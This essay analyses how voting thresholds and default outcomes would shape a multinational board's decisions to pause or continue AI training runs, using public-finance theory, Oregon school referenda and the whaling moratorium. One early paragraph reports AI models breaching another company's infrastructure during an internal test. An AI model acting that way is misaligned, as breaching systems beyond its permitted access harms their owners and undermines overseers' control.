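# Reversion points and moving status quos in votes on AI training already underway

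## Joint AI projects, voting thresholds and training runs

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would have governments build the most powerful AI systems together, or decide together who may build them. A board of member states would vote on the main questions, and the most serious would need more than a simple majority. International organisations have long used such rules, chiefly to stop a narrow majority from forcing large changes on everyone else. The rules are harder to apply to AI development because the activity that members are voting on may continue while they disagree.

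Suppose the board of a joint AI project has nine members with one vote each, and a motion needs six votes to pass. When the board first meets, a company working for the project is already three months into training a new model. A motion to pause the training gets five votes and a motion to continue it gets four, so both fail. The next day the training will still either continue or stop, and the six-vote rule alone does not determine which.

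### Training runs, checkpoints and pauses

A modern AI model is a large neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. A training run is the long computation that sets those weights. It usually begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network vast amounts of text and other data, and the network repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months.

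Post-training then turns the predictor into a usable assistant or agent. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to maximise some reward (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A model in post-training can therefore act on computer systems long before its release. In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models breached the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Both OpenAI and Anthropic attributed some of their models' misbehaviour to their reinforcement learning environments. A board worried about such incidents would have reason to stop the training itself, since delaying a release would not reduce the risk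 inside the laboratory.

Throughout a training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights and the records the training algorithm needs to continue. Developers save them mainly because chips fail, and a crashed run can restart from the latest copy. Checkpoints also make a pause technically simple, because engineers can stop the computation and resume it later, losing at most the work done since the last save. However, chips sit idle during a pause, and the developer loses time to competitors. The last checkpoint keeps the abilities the model had already gained, so staff can still test or use it during a pause, and thieves could steal it if security is poor.

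Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so each major run tends to be larger than the last, a practice known as scaling. The next run may start from scratch or continue from an existing checkpoint with more reinforcement learning. The boundary between runs is therefore partly a matter of convention, and a motion to "pause training" has to specify what it covers.

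OpenAI faced this kind of choice in August 2026. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead so that researchers could check the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Anthropic then disclosed, as Nolan reported, that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Each company decided for itself when to stop, without a vote by any outside body. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, welcomed the pauses but objected that they were ad hoc and asked for predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading developers.

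In what follows, a pause means a temporary stop to training within one project, with the checkpoints kept and the option of resuming. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Halt" for a much larger measure, a worldwide moratorium on frontier development (work on the most advanced systems) until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. They expect this could take decades.

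### Thresholds and blocking minorities

The threshold is the number or share of votes that a motion needs to pass. A simple majority is more than half, so five votes out of nine. Any higher threshold is a supermajority, such as the common two-thirds rule, which requires six out of nine. The board in the example counts its threshold against all nine members, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. If it counted only votes cast and seven members voted, five votes would satisfy a two-thirds rule.

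A blocking minority is the smallest group that can stop a motion by withholding its votes. With *n* members and a threshold of *q* votes, it has *n − q + 1* members. For the nine-member board that gives 9 − 6 + 1 = 4, so any four members can block any motion. Under a simple majority, a blocking group would need five members, enough to pass a motion of its own. The deadlock described at the start could not occur if everyone voted, because the five who wanted a pause would get one.

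Raising the threshold also makes decisions harder to undo. Suppose a motion passes with exactly *q* votes, leaving *n − q* members opposed. To reverse it, the opponents need *q* votes, so *2q − n* members have to change sides.

| Votes needed, out of nine | Smallest blocking minority | Members who must change sides to reverse a decision that barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | 5 | 1 |
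| 6 (two-thirds) | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 1 | 9 |

The usual case for supermajorities is that they make policy harder to reverse. If five votes out of nine are enough, one member that panics, changes government or gives in to pressure can overturn the policy of the whole body. If six are needed, three members have to switch, so a reversal is less likely to be rash. Supermajorities also protect the losing side. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whose work features in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), describe a trade-off between two costs. A higher threshold lowers what they call exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted, but raises decision costs, because more states have to agree.

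Forethought, a research nonprofit, presents its overview as a rough note based partly on conversations with language models, so its details deserve some caution. According to the overview, the strictest voting rules tend to govern money, security and amendments to the founding treaty, and smaller or security-related organisations more often require unanimity. A joint AI project would involve a great deal of money and bear directly on national security, so its members would probably insist on something stricter than five votes out of nine, at least for the decisions they cared about most.

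Many organisations also give their members unequal votes, so a blocking minority is a share of the total vote, which a single state may hold. In the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in economic distress, a member's votes depend largely on the size of its economy, and amendments need 85% of the total. Only the United States has more than 15%, so it is the only member that can block an amendment alone. The nine-member board avoids this complication by giving each member one vote.

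### Proposals for joint projects

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most concrete plan for a joint project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can, and more cheaply. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that set up a shared system of communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen either because they already share intelligence or for their place in the supply chain for advanced chips. Major decisions would need the agreement of two-thirds of the members, which is six, as well as two-thirds of a vote weighted by investment.

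The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. Member states would agree to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with its approval.

Forethought favors a joint project largely because it could slow down. A project with a monopoly on AGI development would face less pressure from competitors, and the plan's author thinks that even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The author accepts that larger runs would bring AGI sooner in exchange for being able to stop and start. Forethought also sees serious drawbacks, since joint control could bring more bureaucracy, weaker decisions and more difficulty keeping secrets, and the plan's author holds the overall view only tentatively. Still, if the power to pause is among the main reasons for having a joint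 project, the rule for how its board can pause is a central part of the design.

No such project exists. The nearest thing to an official step is a joint statement on frontier AI that leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission published on 22 September 2026. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories asked the members of the United Nations to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Convening states is much less than giving them a vote on a particular training run.

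Some governments have begun to build together on a smaller scale. In December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says it will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will be a non-profit, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. It is to work on frontier models and start operating in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is modest next to the largest single training run, which Forethought estimates will cost $1 trillion by the end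 of the decade if present trends hold. EFAI is a joint project of several states, but it has no monopoly and no power to license anyone else's training.

### Why a board would probably inherit a run

A board could avoid the deadlock if it met before any training began and had to approve the first run. The pace of the industry makes this unlikely. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if governments spent a year negotiating a joint project, the largest runs would be about five times bigger by the end of the talks.

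Training runs have also become longer. In a separate analysis of 38 models, Epoch AI found that training time at the frontier has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects run length to level off at around nine months in about 2027, because a developer considering a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. Both estimates are uncertain. The maximum could be six to fourteen months, and developers could reach it between 2025 and 2029.

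Suppose that a developer trains for nine months and then spends three months preparing the next run. If the board first meets on a random day, there is a three-in-four chance that a run is in progress. If the board takes charge of three such developers on independent schedules, the chance that all three are idle is one in 64. Real developers are idle less often because their runs overlap. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was running reinforcement learning on more than one model, along with smaller runs, and preparing a larger one.

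Under Forethought's plan, the project would contract with an existing company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the board would take over from a developer already at work and inherit its commitments to later runs. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so construction of the computing facilities for the next run would begin before the board first met.

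A new laboratory is an exception. EFAI will presumably have no large model in training when it opens, so whoever governs it could vote on the first run before it starts. After that, a run would usually be in progress whenever they met.

A supermajority rule makes it hard to change the reversion point, which is the outcome that takes effect if no motion gets enough votes. Its effect on AI training therefore depends on whether a run has already started. Suppose a nine-member board needs six votes to start or stop a run. Before the run starts, the reversion point is no training, so four members can prevent a run that the other five want. Once the run is under way, the reversion point is continued training, so four members can keep it going when the other five want to stop it.

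## The reversion point: what happens when no motion passes

For the nine-member board, the reversion point, or default, was continued training only because no rule required the company to stop when members disagreed.

The reversion point can differ from the status quo, which is the policy in force when members vote. Suppose a city is spending $50 million on parks this year, so the status quo is $50 million. If the parks budget runs out every December unless the council passes a new one, the reversion point is zero. If the old budget carries over, it is $50 million.

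Rejecting a proposal is also different from adopting its opposite. A council that votes down a cut to $40 million has not voted for $50 million, and most members may have wanted $45 million. The reversion point then determines the parks' budget.

A failed vote does not necessarily return members to the position they were in before the body existed. Under Forethought's plan, their promise not to train very large models without the project's approval would presumably still bind them during a deadlock, so a government on the losing side would not regain the freedom it had before it joined.

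The standard theory of reversion points comes from research on local public spending. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal used "the status quo or fall-back position" for the situation that prevails if voters reject a proposal. They noted that the law generally fixes this position and that the proposer cannot change it. The phrase "reversion point" appears in a section title of their follow-up paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979).

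### Why a bad default helps the proposer

Economists had often assumed that majority voting produces the median voter's favourite level of spending. If each voter has one favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite beats any alternative in a head-to-head vote. Competing politicians should therefore end up offering it. Romer and Rosenthal objected that many votes involve no competition. A school superintendent or a highway department writes a single proposal, and voters can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal called this proposer the agenda setter and assumed that it wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because it sincerely believes in the service.

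Suppose the nine-member board votes each year on the joint project's computing budget. Member 1 wants to spend $1 billion, member 2 wants $2 billion, and so on up to member 9. Of any two budgets, each member prefers the one closer to their own figure. The project's director wants $10 billion and writes the only motion, which the board cannot amend. The director needs six votes, and the easiest to win are those of members 4 to 9. Member 4 is the hardest of these to persuade and is therefore the pivotal member, whose vote decides whether the motion passes.

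Let *m* be the ideal budget of member 4, the pivotal member, and *q* the reversion point. When *q* is below *m*, member 4 will accept a budget above *m* if it is no farther from *m* than *q* is. (As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, an indifferent member votes yes.) The largest budget member 4 will accept is therefore *m + (m − q)*, or *2m − q*. The director asks for the smaller of that amount and $10 billion.

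Here *m* is 4. If the project gets nothing when the motion fails, *q* is 0 and the director can get $8 billion. If it gets $3 billion, the director can get only $5 billion. The guaranteed $3 billion leaves the project with less money because member 4 has less to lose by voting no. A default of $5 billion already exceeds what member 4 wants, so no increase can win six votes and the budget stays at $5 billion.

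Members 1 to 6 all prefer a budget of $5 billion to one of $8 billion. Two-thirds of the board would therefore be better off if the director could spend $3 billion without asking them. Romer and Rosenthal likewise concluded that taxpayers may do better when officials can levy some tax without a vote, a result they called "seemingly perverse".

The exact formula assumes that members care only about distance from their ideal. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that, in majority votes, raising the default never increases the budget the setter can pass, as long as the default is below the median voter's ideal. They illustrated this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. But in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the condition of the old one,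 provided a new bridge was worth building. They also warned that laws under which federal programmes expire unless Congress renews them could help agencies obtain larger budgets for the same reason.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon offered a way to test the model because its school districts had very different defaults, largely for historical reasons. Each district could raise a certain amount in local tax without asking its voters. In Romer and Rosenthal's somewhat simplified account, the state calculated this amount by taking the district's 1916 spending and adding 6% a year, compounded. By 1971 the allowance had grown to about 25 times the 1916 figure, but in many districts it was still zero or far too little to run the schools, and anything more required a referendum. If the median voter decided the outcome, districts with similar populations should have spent similar amounts whatever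 their allowance, whereas Romer and Rosenthal's model predicted that districts with a low allowance would spend more.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes in 1971 for the following school year. They modelled each district's proposed spending per pupil, allowing for family income, the number of pupils per family and the cost to a typical household of an extra dollar per pupil. They also estimated that a district needed at least about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open, with a standard error of $39. The average first proposal was $957.

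Proposals were 14.3% higher in districts just below the $211 level, where a "no" vote threatened to close the schools, than in districts just above it. The underlying estimate was nearly three times its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The votes were also fairly close, averaging about 53.5% in favour on the first attempt, roughly as one would expect if superintendents were asking for almost as much as voters would accept.

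The simple formula was less accurate when the default was above the $211 level. It predicts that proposals fall as the default rises, until the default reaches the pivotal voter's ideal, but proposals rose by about 0.19% for every 1% increase in the default. In Romer and Rosenthal's fuller model, where the setter does not know who will turn out to vote, the effect could go in either direction. The Oregon data are therefore much stronger evidence that the threat of closure raises spending than they are for the exact formula.

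Voters also misjudged the default. State aid averaged $229 per pupil and would have arrived whether or not the local budget passed, but people voted almost as though it did not exist. In many districts the true default was enough to keep the schools open, but voters acted as if it was not, which gave superintendents more leverage. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) extended the theory to cases where only the proposer knows for certain what will follow a failed vote, so voters have to treat the proposal as a clue.

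Oregon let districts vote again after a defeat, and the repeated votes show how the threat of closure worked in practice. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Most superintendents hardly reduced their requests after losing. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. In some districts the number of "no" votes fell even though turnout rose substantially. Ladha and colleagues suggested that some voters changed their minds as closure came closer. Closures were rare, but in a few districts defeat did shut the schools for several months.

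The effect probably depends on who makes the proposals. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) reported a similar pattern among large districts in Oregon between 1981 and 1986.

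A comparison between districts cannot rule out other explanations, because districts that spent little in 1916 may differ from the rest in ways that income and enrolment do not capture. A change in the law helps with this problem. In the late 1980s, about 100 of Oregon's 303 districts still had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for their whole local levy every year, according to Education Week (1989). In 1987 voters approved a "safety net", allowing districts that lost their vote to keep taxing at the previous year's rate. The new default therefore depended on earlier decisions, which causes complications of its own when a body votes repeatedly. *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1987) reported that 19 districts fell back on the safety net after levy defeats that August, and another 18 did so after votes in mid-September.

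Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared budget votes before the change with those held from 1987 to 1990. They found that the safety net sharply limited setters' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison, because the default changed for existing districts that had not chosen their own allowance.

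### Defaults that no motion can change

The director in the budget example gains by controlling what the board votes on, but some defaults would survive even if every member could propose a motion. To find them, number the *N* members from the lowest ideal budget to the highest, and let *M* be the number of votes needed, where *M* is more than half of *N*.

To raise the budget above the default, *M* members must want more than the default. The *M* members most likely to agree are those with the highest ideals, members *N − M + 1* to *N*, so an increase can pass only if the default is below the ideal of member *N − M + 1*. Likewise, a cut needs the support of members 1 to *M*, so it can pass only if the default is above the ideal of member *M*. A default between those two ideals stays in place.

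For the nine-member board with a six-vote threshold, member *N − M + 1* is member 4 and member *M* is member 6. No motion can change a default between $4 billion and $6 billion. At $5 billion, members 6 to 9 want more and members 1 to 4 want less, so each side has four votes and needs six. The table gives the range for other thresholds and the budget the director could obtain if a failed vote meant no money.

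| Votes needed, out of nine | Defaults that no motion can change | Budget the director gets if the default is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 billion only | $10 billion |
| 6 | $4 billion to $6 billion | $8 billion |
| 7 | $3 billion to $7 billion | $6 billion |
| 9 | $1 billion to $9 billion | $2 billion |

A higher threshold limits what an ambitious proposer can extract from a low default, which is an argument for supermajorities. But it also widens the range of defaults that the board cannot change, including some that most members dislike. At a default of $6 billion, five members want to spend less, but they cannot lower it under the six-vote rule.

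Banks and Duggan (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, studied this range in a more general setting. They call it the core, the set of policies that no group with enough votes would agree to replace. In their model, a randomly chosen member makes a proposal and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the default applies for that round, and the process repeats until something passes. When members disagree along a single scale, such as how much to spend, a default inside the core is the only possible outcome, however patient the members are. When the default lies outside the core, members always agree to move away from it.

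Banks and Duggan also found that very patient members end up close to the core wherever the default started, because they can reject a bad offer and wait for another proposer. The director's advantage from a low default thus depends partly on being the only proposer and on members being unwilling to wait. A default inside the core survives without either condition.

The single scale is an important assumption. If members vote on several issues at once, such as spending, security and the location of data centres, somebody can usually build a majority for a package that changes the default. Under majority rule there is then almost never a core. Under unanimity, the core contains every policy that cannot be improved without making some member worse off. On a board that needs six votes out of nine, members who disagree about spending may still find a trade that wins over a sixth vote.

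Votes with only two options, such as whether to pause a training run, work much like votes along a single scale.

### Spending that continues and spending that stops

The United States federal budget contains both kinds of default. *Persistence of Power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, 2016) distinguishes decisions that remain in effect without new legislation, such as Social Security and welfare spending, from decisions that need a new vote in every budget cycle. Budget specialists call the first kind mandatory spending and the second discretionary spending.

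Discretionary spending pays for most federal agencies. If Congress and the president have not agreed on an agency's funding when the fiscal year begins on 1 October, the agency loses its authority to spend. Until they agree, it has to stop most of its work, apart from activities such as protecting life and property, and send most of its staff home. Social Security pensions are still paid during a shutdown, even if legislators have also failed to agree about pensions, because the law that authorises them does not need renewing each year.

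The default also changes who has to build a coalition. A member of Congress who wants smaller pensions has to get a new law passed, while one who wants a smaller agency can withhold support from its funding bill. If that bill fails, though, the agency's funding drops close to zero. A member who would like to cut the agency by a tenth may therefore vote for an increase to avoid a shutdown, just as member 4 accepts $8 billion to avoid getting nothing.

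### Joint programmes when members disagree

Governments often insist on unanimity when they set up a programme together, because a state that can refuse should never end up worse off than it was on its own. This reasoning holds for the original agreement, when refusing leaves everyone where they were, but not once the programme is running. A government that then refuses to approve a change is still a member and still pays its share, and the programme continues under the old terms.

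In *The joint-decision trap* (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf made this point about the European Community and German federalism. He used the term "default condition" for what happens when the parties fail to agree. If a joint programme is already running, disagreement leaves it in place, and members do not go back to acting alone. In West Germany, many national programmes needed the nearly unanimous consent of the federal states, or Länder. Scharpf recalled in *Community and Autonomy* that he and his colleagues had blamed this requirement for blockages and poor results in several fields. His main European example was the Common Agricultural Policy, the Community's shared system of farm support. If ministers could not agree on a reform, the old support continued, and no member could simply return to its own farm policy.

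Scharpf argued that dissatisfied governments kept such arrangements because each preferred the existing programme, despite its faults, to either giving the centre more power or breaking the programme up. The result was "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress".

Scharpf wrote the article in 1983 and 1984, before the Community adopted its single-market programme, which went much further than his argument would suggest. Blom-Hansen (1999), in *Avoiding the 'joint-decision trap'*, used relations between levels of government in Scandinavia to argue that shared decision-making does not inevitably produce a trap, though such traps may be more common than Scharpf thought. Both objections concern how often members fail to agree. When members do fail, the default still applies and an existing programme continues.

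A member of a joint AI project could still withdraw, but it would give up its vote, and the other members could continue the training run it had objected to.

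## How a cautious threshold can protect continued training

Governments that asked for a six-vote threshold on a nine-member AI board would probably do so out of caution. If the project is already training a model, the same threshold can have the opposite effect. The argument runs as follows:

1. A threshold above half protects the reversion point.
2. Once a training run is under way, and if no rule provides otherwise, the reversion point is more training.
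3. More training is riskier than stopping.
4. Therefore, a board that raises the threshold for every decision makes the riskier outcome harder to stop.

The argument applies only to runs that the board has inherited or already approved, because the same threshold makes a new run harder to start.

### Why supermajorities usually favour existing policy

Mathematically, a supermajority rule does not have to protect existing policy, as the political scientist Adam Przeworski pointed out in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, Przeworski (2009). A legislature could write a rule that favours a named option whether or not it is current policy. For example, a rule could make abortion law stricter unless two-thirds of members objected. Przeworski knew of no real rule like this. In practice, he wrote, supermajority rules protect the status quo "whatever the status quo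 happens to be".

A training run can easily be put under either a stop rule, where training continues unless enough members vote to stop it, or a renewal rule, where training halts unless enough members vote to continue it. A six-vote threshold makes training harder to stop under a stop rule and harder to continue under a renewal rule.

Przeworski also listed reasons for favouring one option over another, and the most relevant here is that some mistakes are worse than others. Courts presume innocence because they would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A cautious group may similarly prefer a state of the world it knows to an innovation. A board might adopt a six-vote rule for that reason, but a training run in progress is not a state the board knows, because the model may be gaining abilities that nobody has tested yet.

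A high threshold also limits what a board can do when it acts. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, argues that supermajority rules make legal changes smaller as well as rarer. In the budget example, the most the director could obtain fell as the threshold rose. If training continues when a motion fails, the longest pause the board can approve also gets shorter as the threshold rises.

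Training continues by default because of how companies and contracts work, so the project's founders could change that default. A run goes on until somebody stops it, and the company's contract would probably oblige it to finish. But a treaty could ban large runs outright, as the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a deadlocked vote would then leave the ban in place.

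### How much the default matters on a nine-member board

Suppose each of the nine members independently favours stopping a run with probability 0.6, otherwise favours continuing it, and votes accordingly. On average, 5.4 members want to stop, which is more than half but fewer than six.

The chance that exactly *k* members want to stop is *C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ*, where *C(9, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. Adding the results for six, seven, eight and nine members gives a 0.48 chance that at least six want to stop. Under a stop rule, training therefore continues with probability 0.52. Under a renewal rule, it continues only if at least six members want it to, which has probability 0.10. With a simple majority, training continues with probability 0.27 under either rule, because nine voters cannot tie.

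| Votes needed, out of nine | Training continues under a stop rule | Training continues under a renewal rule | Neither side has enough votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.99 | less than 0.001 | 0.99 |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six nearly doubles the chance that training continues under a stop rule and cuts it by more than half under a renewal rule. With the threshold at six, the two rules produce different outcomes only in the 42% of cases in which neither side has six votes.

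Both rules sometimes defeat a majority. Under a six-vote stop rule, the probability that exactly five members want to stop but training continues is 0.25. Under a six-vote renewal rule, the probability that exactly five members want to continue but training halts is 0.17. Someone who thought these mistakes equally bad would prefer a simple majority, which avoids both. Preferring a renewal rule therefore requires judging that wrongly continuing is worse than wrongly stopping.

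### When members do not decide independently

Real governments see much of the same evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an alarming incident has occurred, and each member favours stopping with probability 0.9 if it has and 0.3 if it has not. The average is still 0.6, but members now tend to agree. Training continues with probability 0.49 under a six-vote stop rule and 0.36 under a six-vote renewal rule, so the default matters much less.

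The default matters more when governments stay in the same camps from vote to vote. If a decision needs six of nine votes, and the same five governments always want to stop while the same four always want to continue, neither side ever has enough votes and the default decides every time.

Powerful states may also refuse to join on equal terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers votes by states on rules built into AI chips, argues that without a veto over new rules, a major state could face collusion by the others. They could, for example, throttle a type of chip that mainly that state uses. Major states would therefore have a strong incentive to negotiate a veto. Giving one of the nine members a veto, while keeping the six-vote threshold, raises the chance that training continues from 0.52 to 0.64 under a stop rule and lowers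 it from 0.10 to 0.07 under a renewal rule.

The calculation also assumes that members would vote the same way under either rule. But a government may vote to continue mainly because it knows a failed motion will shut down the project's main run, much as some Oregon voters approved school budgets to keep the schools open.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, has had the same voting threshold before and after its default changed. Its binding rules, including catch limits, are in an annex to the treaty called the Schedule. Amending the Schedule requires three-quarters of the yes and no votes, with abstentions not counted (Mercer, 1980, *Canadian Delegation Report, 32nd Annual Meeting, International Whaling Commission*).

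In 1972 a United Nations conference voted 52–0 for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Whaling commission is marking its 70th anniversary*, similar proposals failed at the International Whaling Commission that year and in each of the next two years. The later votes show how much the threshold mattered.

| Year | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Share in favour | Votes needed to amend the Schedule |
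|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Ban commercial whaling | 13–9–2 | 59% | 17 |
| 1981 | Ban commercial whaling | 16–8–3 | 67% | 18 |
| 1982 | Set commercial catch limits at zero | 25–7–5 | 78% | 24 |
| 2006 | Declare the moratorium no longer necessary (non-binding) | 33–32–1 | 51% | 49 |
| 2018 | Allow commercial catches from healthy stocks | 27–41–2 | 40% | 51 |

In 1980 and 1981, most members that took a side wanted to end commercial whaling, but it continued. At the 1980 meeting, the 24 governments approved the ban by 14 votes to nine in a committee, where a simple majority was enough. The ban then failed in the full session, and Mercer reported that the Commission set quotas totalling 14,076 whales for the next season.

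Britain and the United States led the campaign for a ban in 1981. Reuters' *Appeal for Ban on Commercial Whaling by President Ronald Reagan Rejected* (1981) noted that several new countries had joined the Commission, but the motion still fell two votes short. A year later it passed with one vote more than it needed, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Between 1980 and 1982, votes against fell only from nine to seven, while participating governments rose from 24 to 37. The ban probably passed more because new members joined than because old ones changed their minds.

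The amendment set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1986 coastal season and the 1985/86 season at sea, "and thereafter". According to the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018), the Commission promised to assess the effects by 1990 and to consider other limits. But the amendment had no end date, so zero became the reversion point, and the whaling countries needed three-quarters of the votes to change it.

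Some supporters of the ban had not asked for something so durable. The British minister Jerry Wiggin told the 1981 meeting that Britain was proposing a moratorium, which members might consider lifting if whaling could safely resume. In *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment*, Morishita and Goodman (2011) point out that the amendment contains no language permanently prohibiting commercial whaling. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that the Commission had never properly considered changing the ban, despite its duty to do so by 1990. Even if Japan was right about that duty, the ban did not lapse when the Commission missed the deadline.

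The threshold's role in keeping the ban is less clear than its role in delaying it. Green Left's *Whaling moratorium threatened* reported that in 2006 a majority of one backed a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". At the same meeting, members rejected Japan's proposal to let coastal communities take 150 minke whales a year. The majority that backed the declaration might not have supported lifting the whole ban in a binding vote.

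In 2018 Japan proposed a committee that would recommend commercial catch limits for healthy whale populations. The same package would have reduced the threshold for amending the Schedule to a simple majority, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). The package lost by 27 votes to 41, so by then the ban on commercial whaling had enough support to survive even under a simple majority.

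The threshold also blocks further protection for whales. In 2024 a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic needed 41 votes to pass. It won 40, with 14 against, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC member states block plans to restart commercial whaling*. The proposal failed again in 2026. At that meeting Grenada withdrew a draft resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, as *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reported, so both defaults stayed in place.

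Members of the Commission do not vote independently. Earth Negotiations Bulletin found the 2018 vote on the sanctuary almost identical to the 2016 vote. The Independent's *Japan fails to take control of whaling commission* reported that Japan had spent a decade securing other members' votes with foreign aid. An AI board could easily divide in the same way, with smaller members following whichever large state supplied their chips or security.

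The moratorium also binds only governments that accept it. A government that objects to an amendment in time is exempt from it, and Norway and Russia still have objections in force. Japan withdrew its objection in the late 1980s, but left the treaty after losing the 2018 vote. In July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and ended its hunts in the Antarctic. The Commission has no power to enforce its rules (Mongabay, *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40*, 2026). A joint AI project would face the same problem if a government that lost a renewal vote could leave and train models with its own chips.

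The Commission has also used rules close to both types for one activity, the whale hunts that Indigenous communities in Alaska, Greenland, Russia and St Vincent and the Grenadines carry out under special quotas. These quotas used to cover a fixed number of years, so the hunters needed a new three-quarters vote each time. In 2012 the Commission approved larger quotas for several hunts but not for Greenland's, which had to wait until 2014. In 2018 members voted 58–7, with five abstentions, to extend the quotas automatically every six years from 2026. The quotas are extended only if scientists advise that the catch will not harm the stock, no country that relies on the stock asks for a change, and the hunt continues much as before. The hunters had asked for relief from the uncertainty of repeated votes, and some governments worried that the Commission was giving up oversight. An AI board choosing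 between a stop rule and a renewal rule would similarly have to weigh predictability for the people doing the work against regular control over it.

### Whether stopping is safer

The most disputed premise is that more training is riskier than stopping. If developers outside the project keep training, a pause may let a less careful one take the lead. In 1980, Canada made a similar argument against the whaling ban. According to Mercer, Canada feared that whaling countries would lodge objections and then catch more whales than the existing limits allowed.

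This objection is stronger when the project's lead is small. A project with no close rival can pause for a few months without losing its lead, but one with a competitor weeks behind may not be able to. Whatever the lead, the objection is a reason to consider which default to set. It doesn't justify a uniform six-vote rule, because that rule makes the default depend on whether a run happened to have started. Members who believe that stopping is more dangerous could instead choose continued training as the default, for reasons they could state and later revisit.

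Replacing a stop rule with a renewal rule changes the outcome only when neither side has enough votes. The change in expected harm from training is therefore the probability of deadlock multiplied by the average difference in harm (halting minus continuing) in those cases. With six votes needed, the probability of deadlock is 0.42 in the example above. The renewal rule lowers expected harm if continuing is more dangerous in those cases and raises it if halting is.

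An evenly divided board may indicate that the two risks are similar in size, which would make the default less important. But governments can also divide evenly because their commercial interests differ, and then the split is weak evidence about the danger.

### Ambiguous motions and stops without a vote

A chair can ask members whether to stop the run or whether to continue it. On the board that split five to four, both motions failed. Continuing was probably still the default, because the company's staff will probably keep training until someone gives them a valid order to stop.

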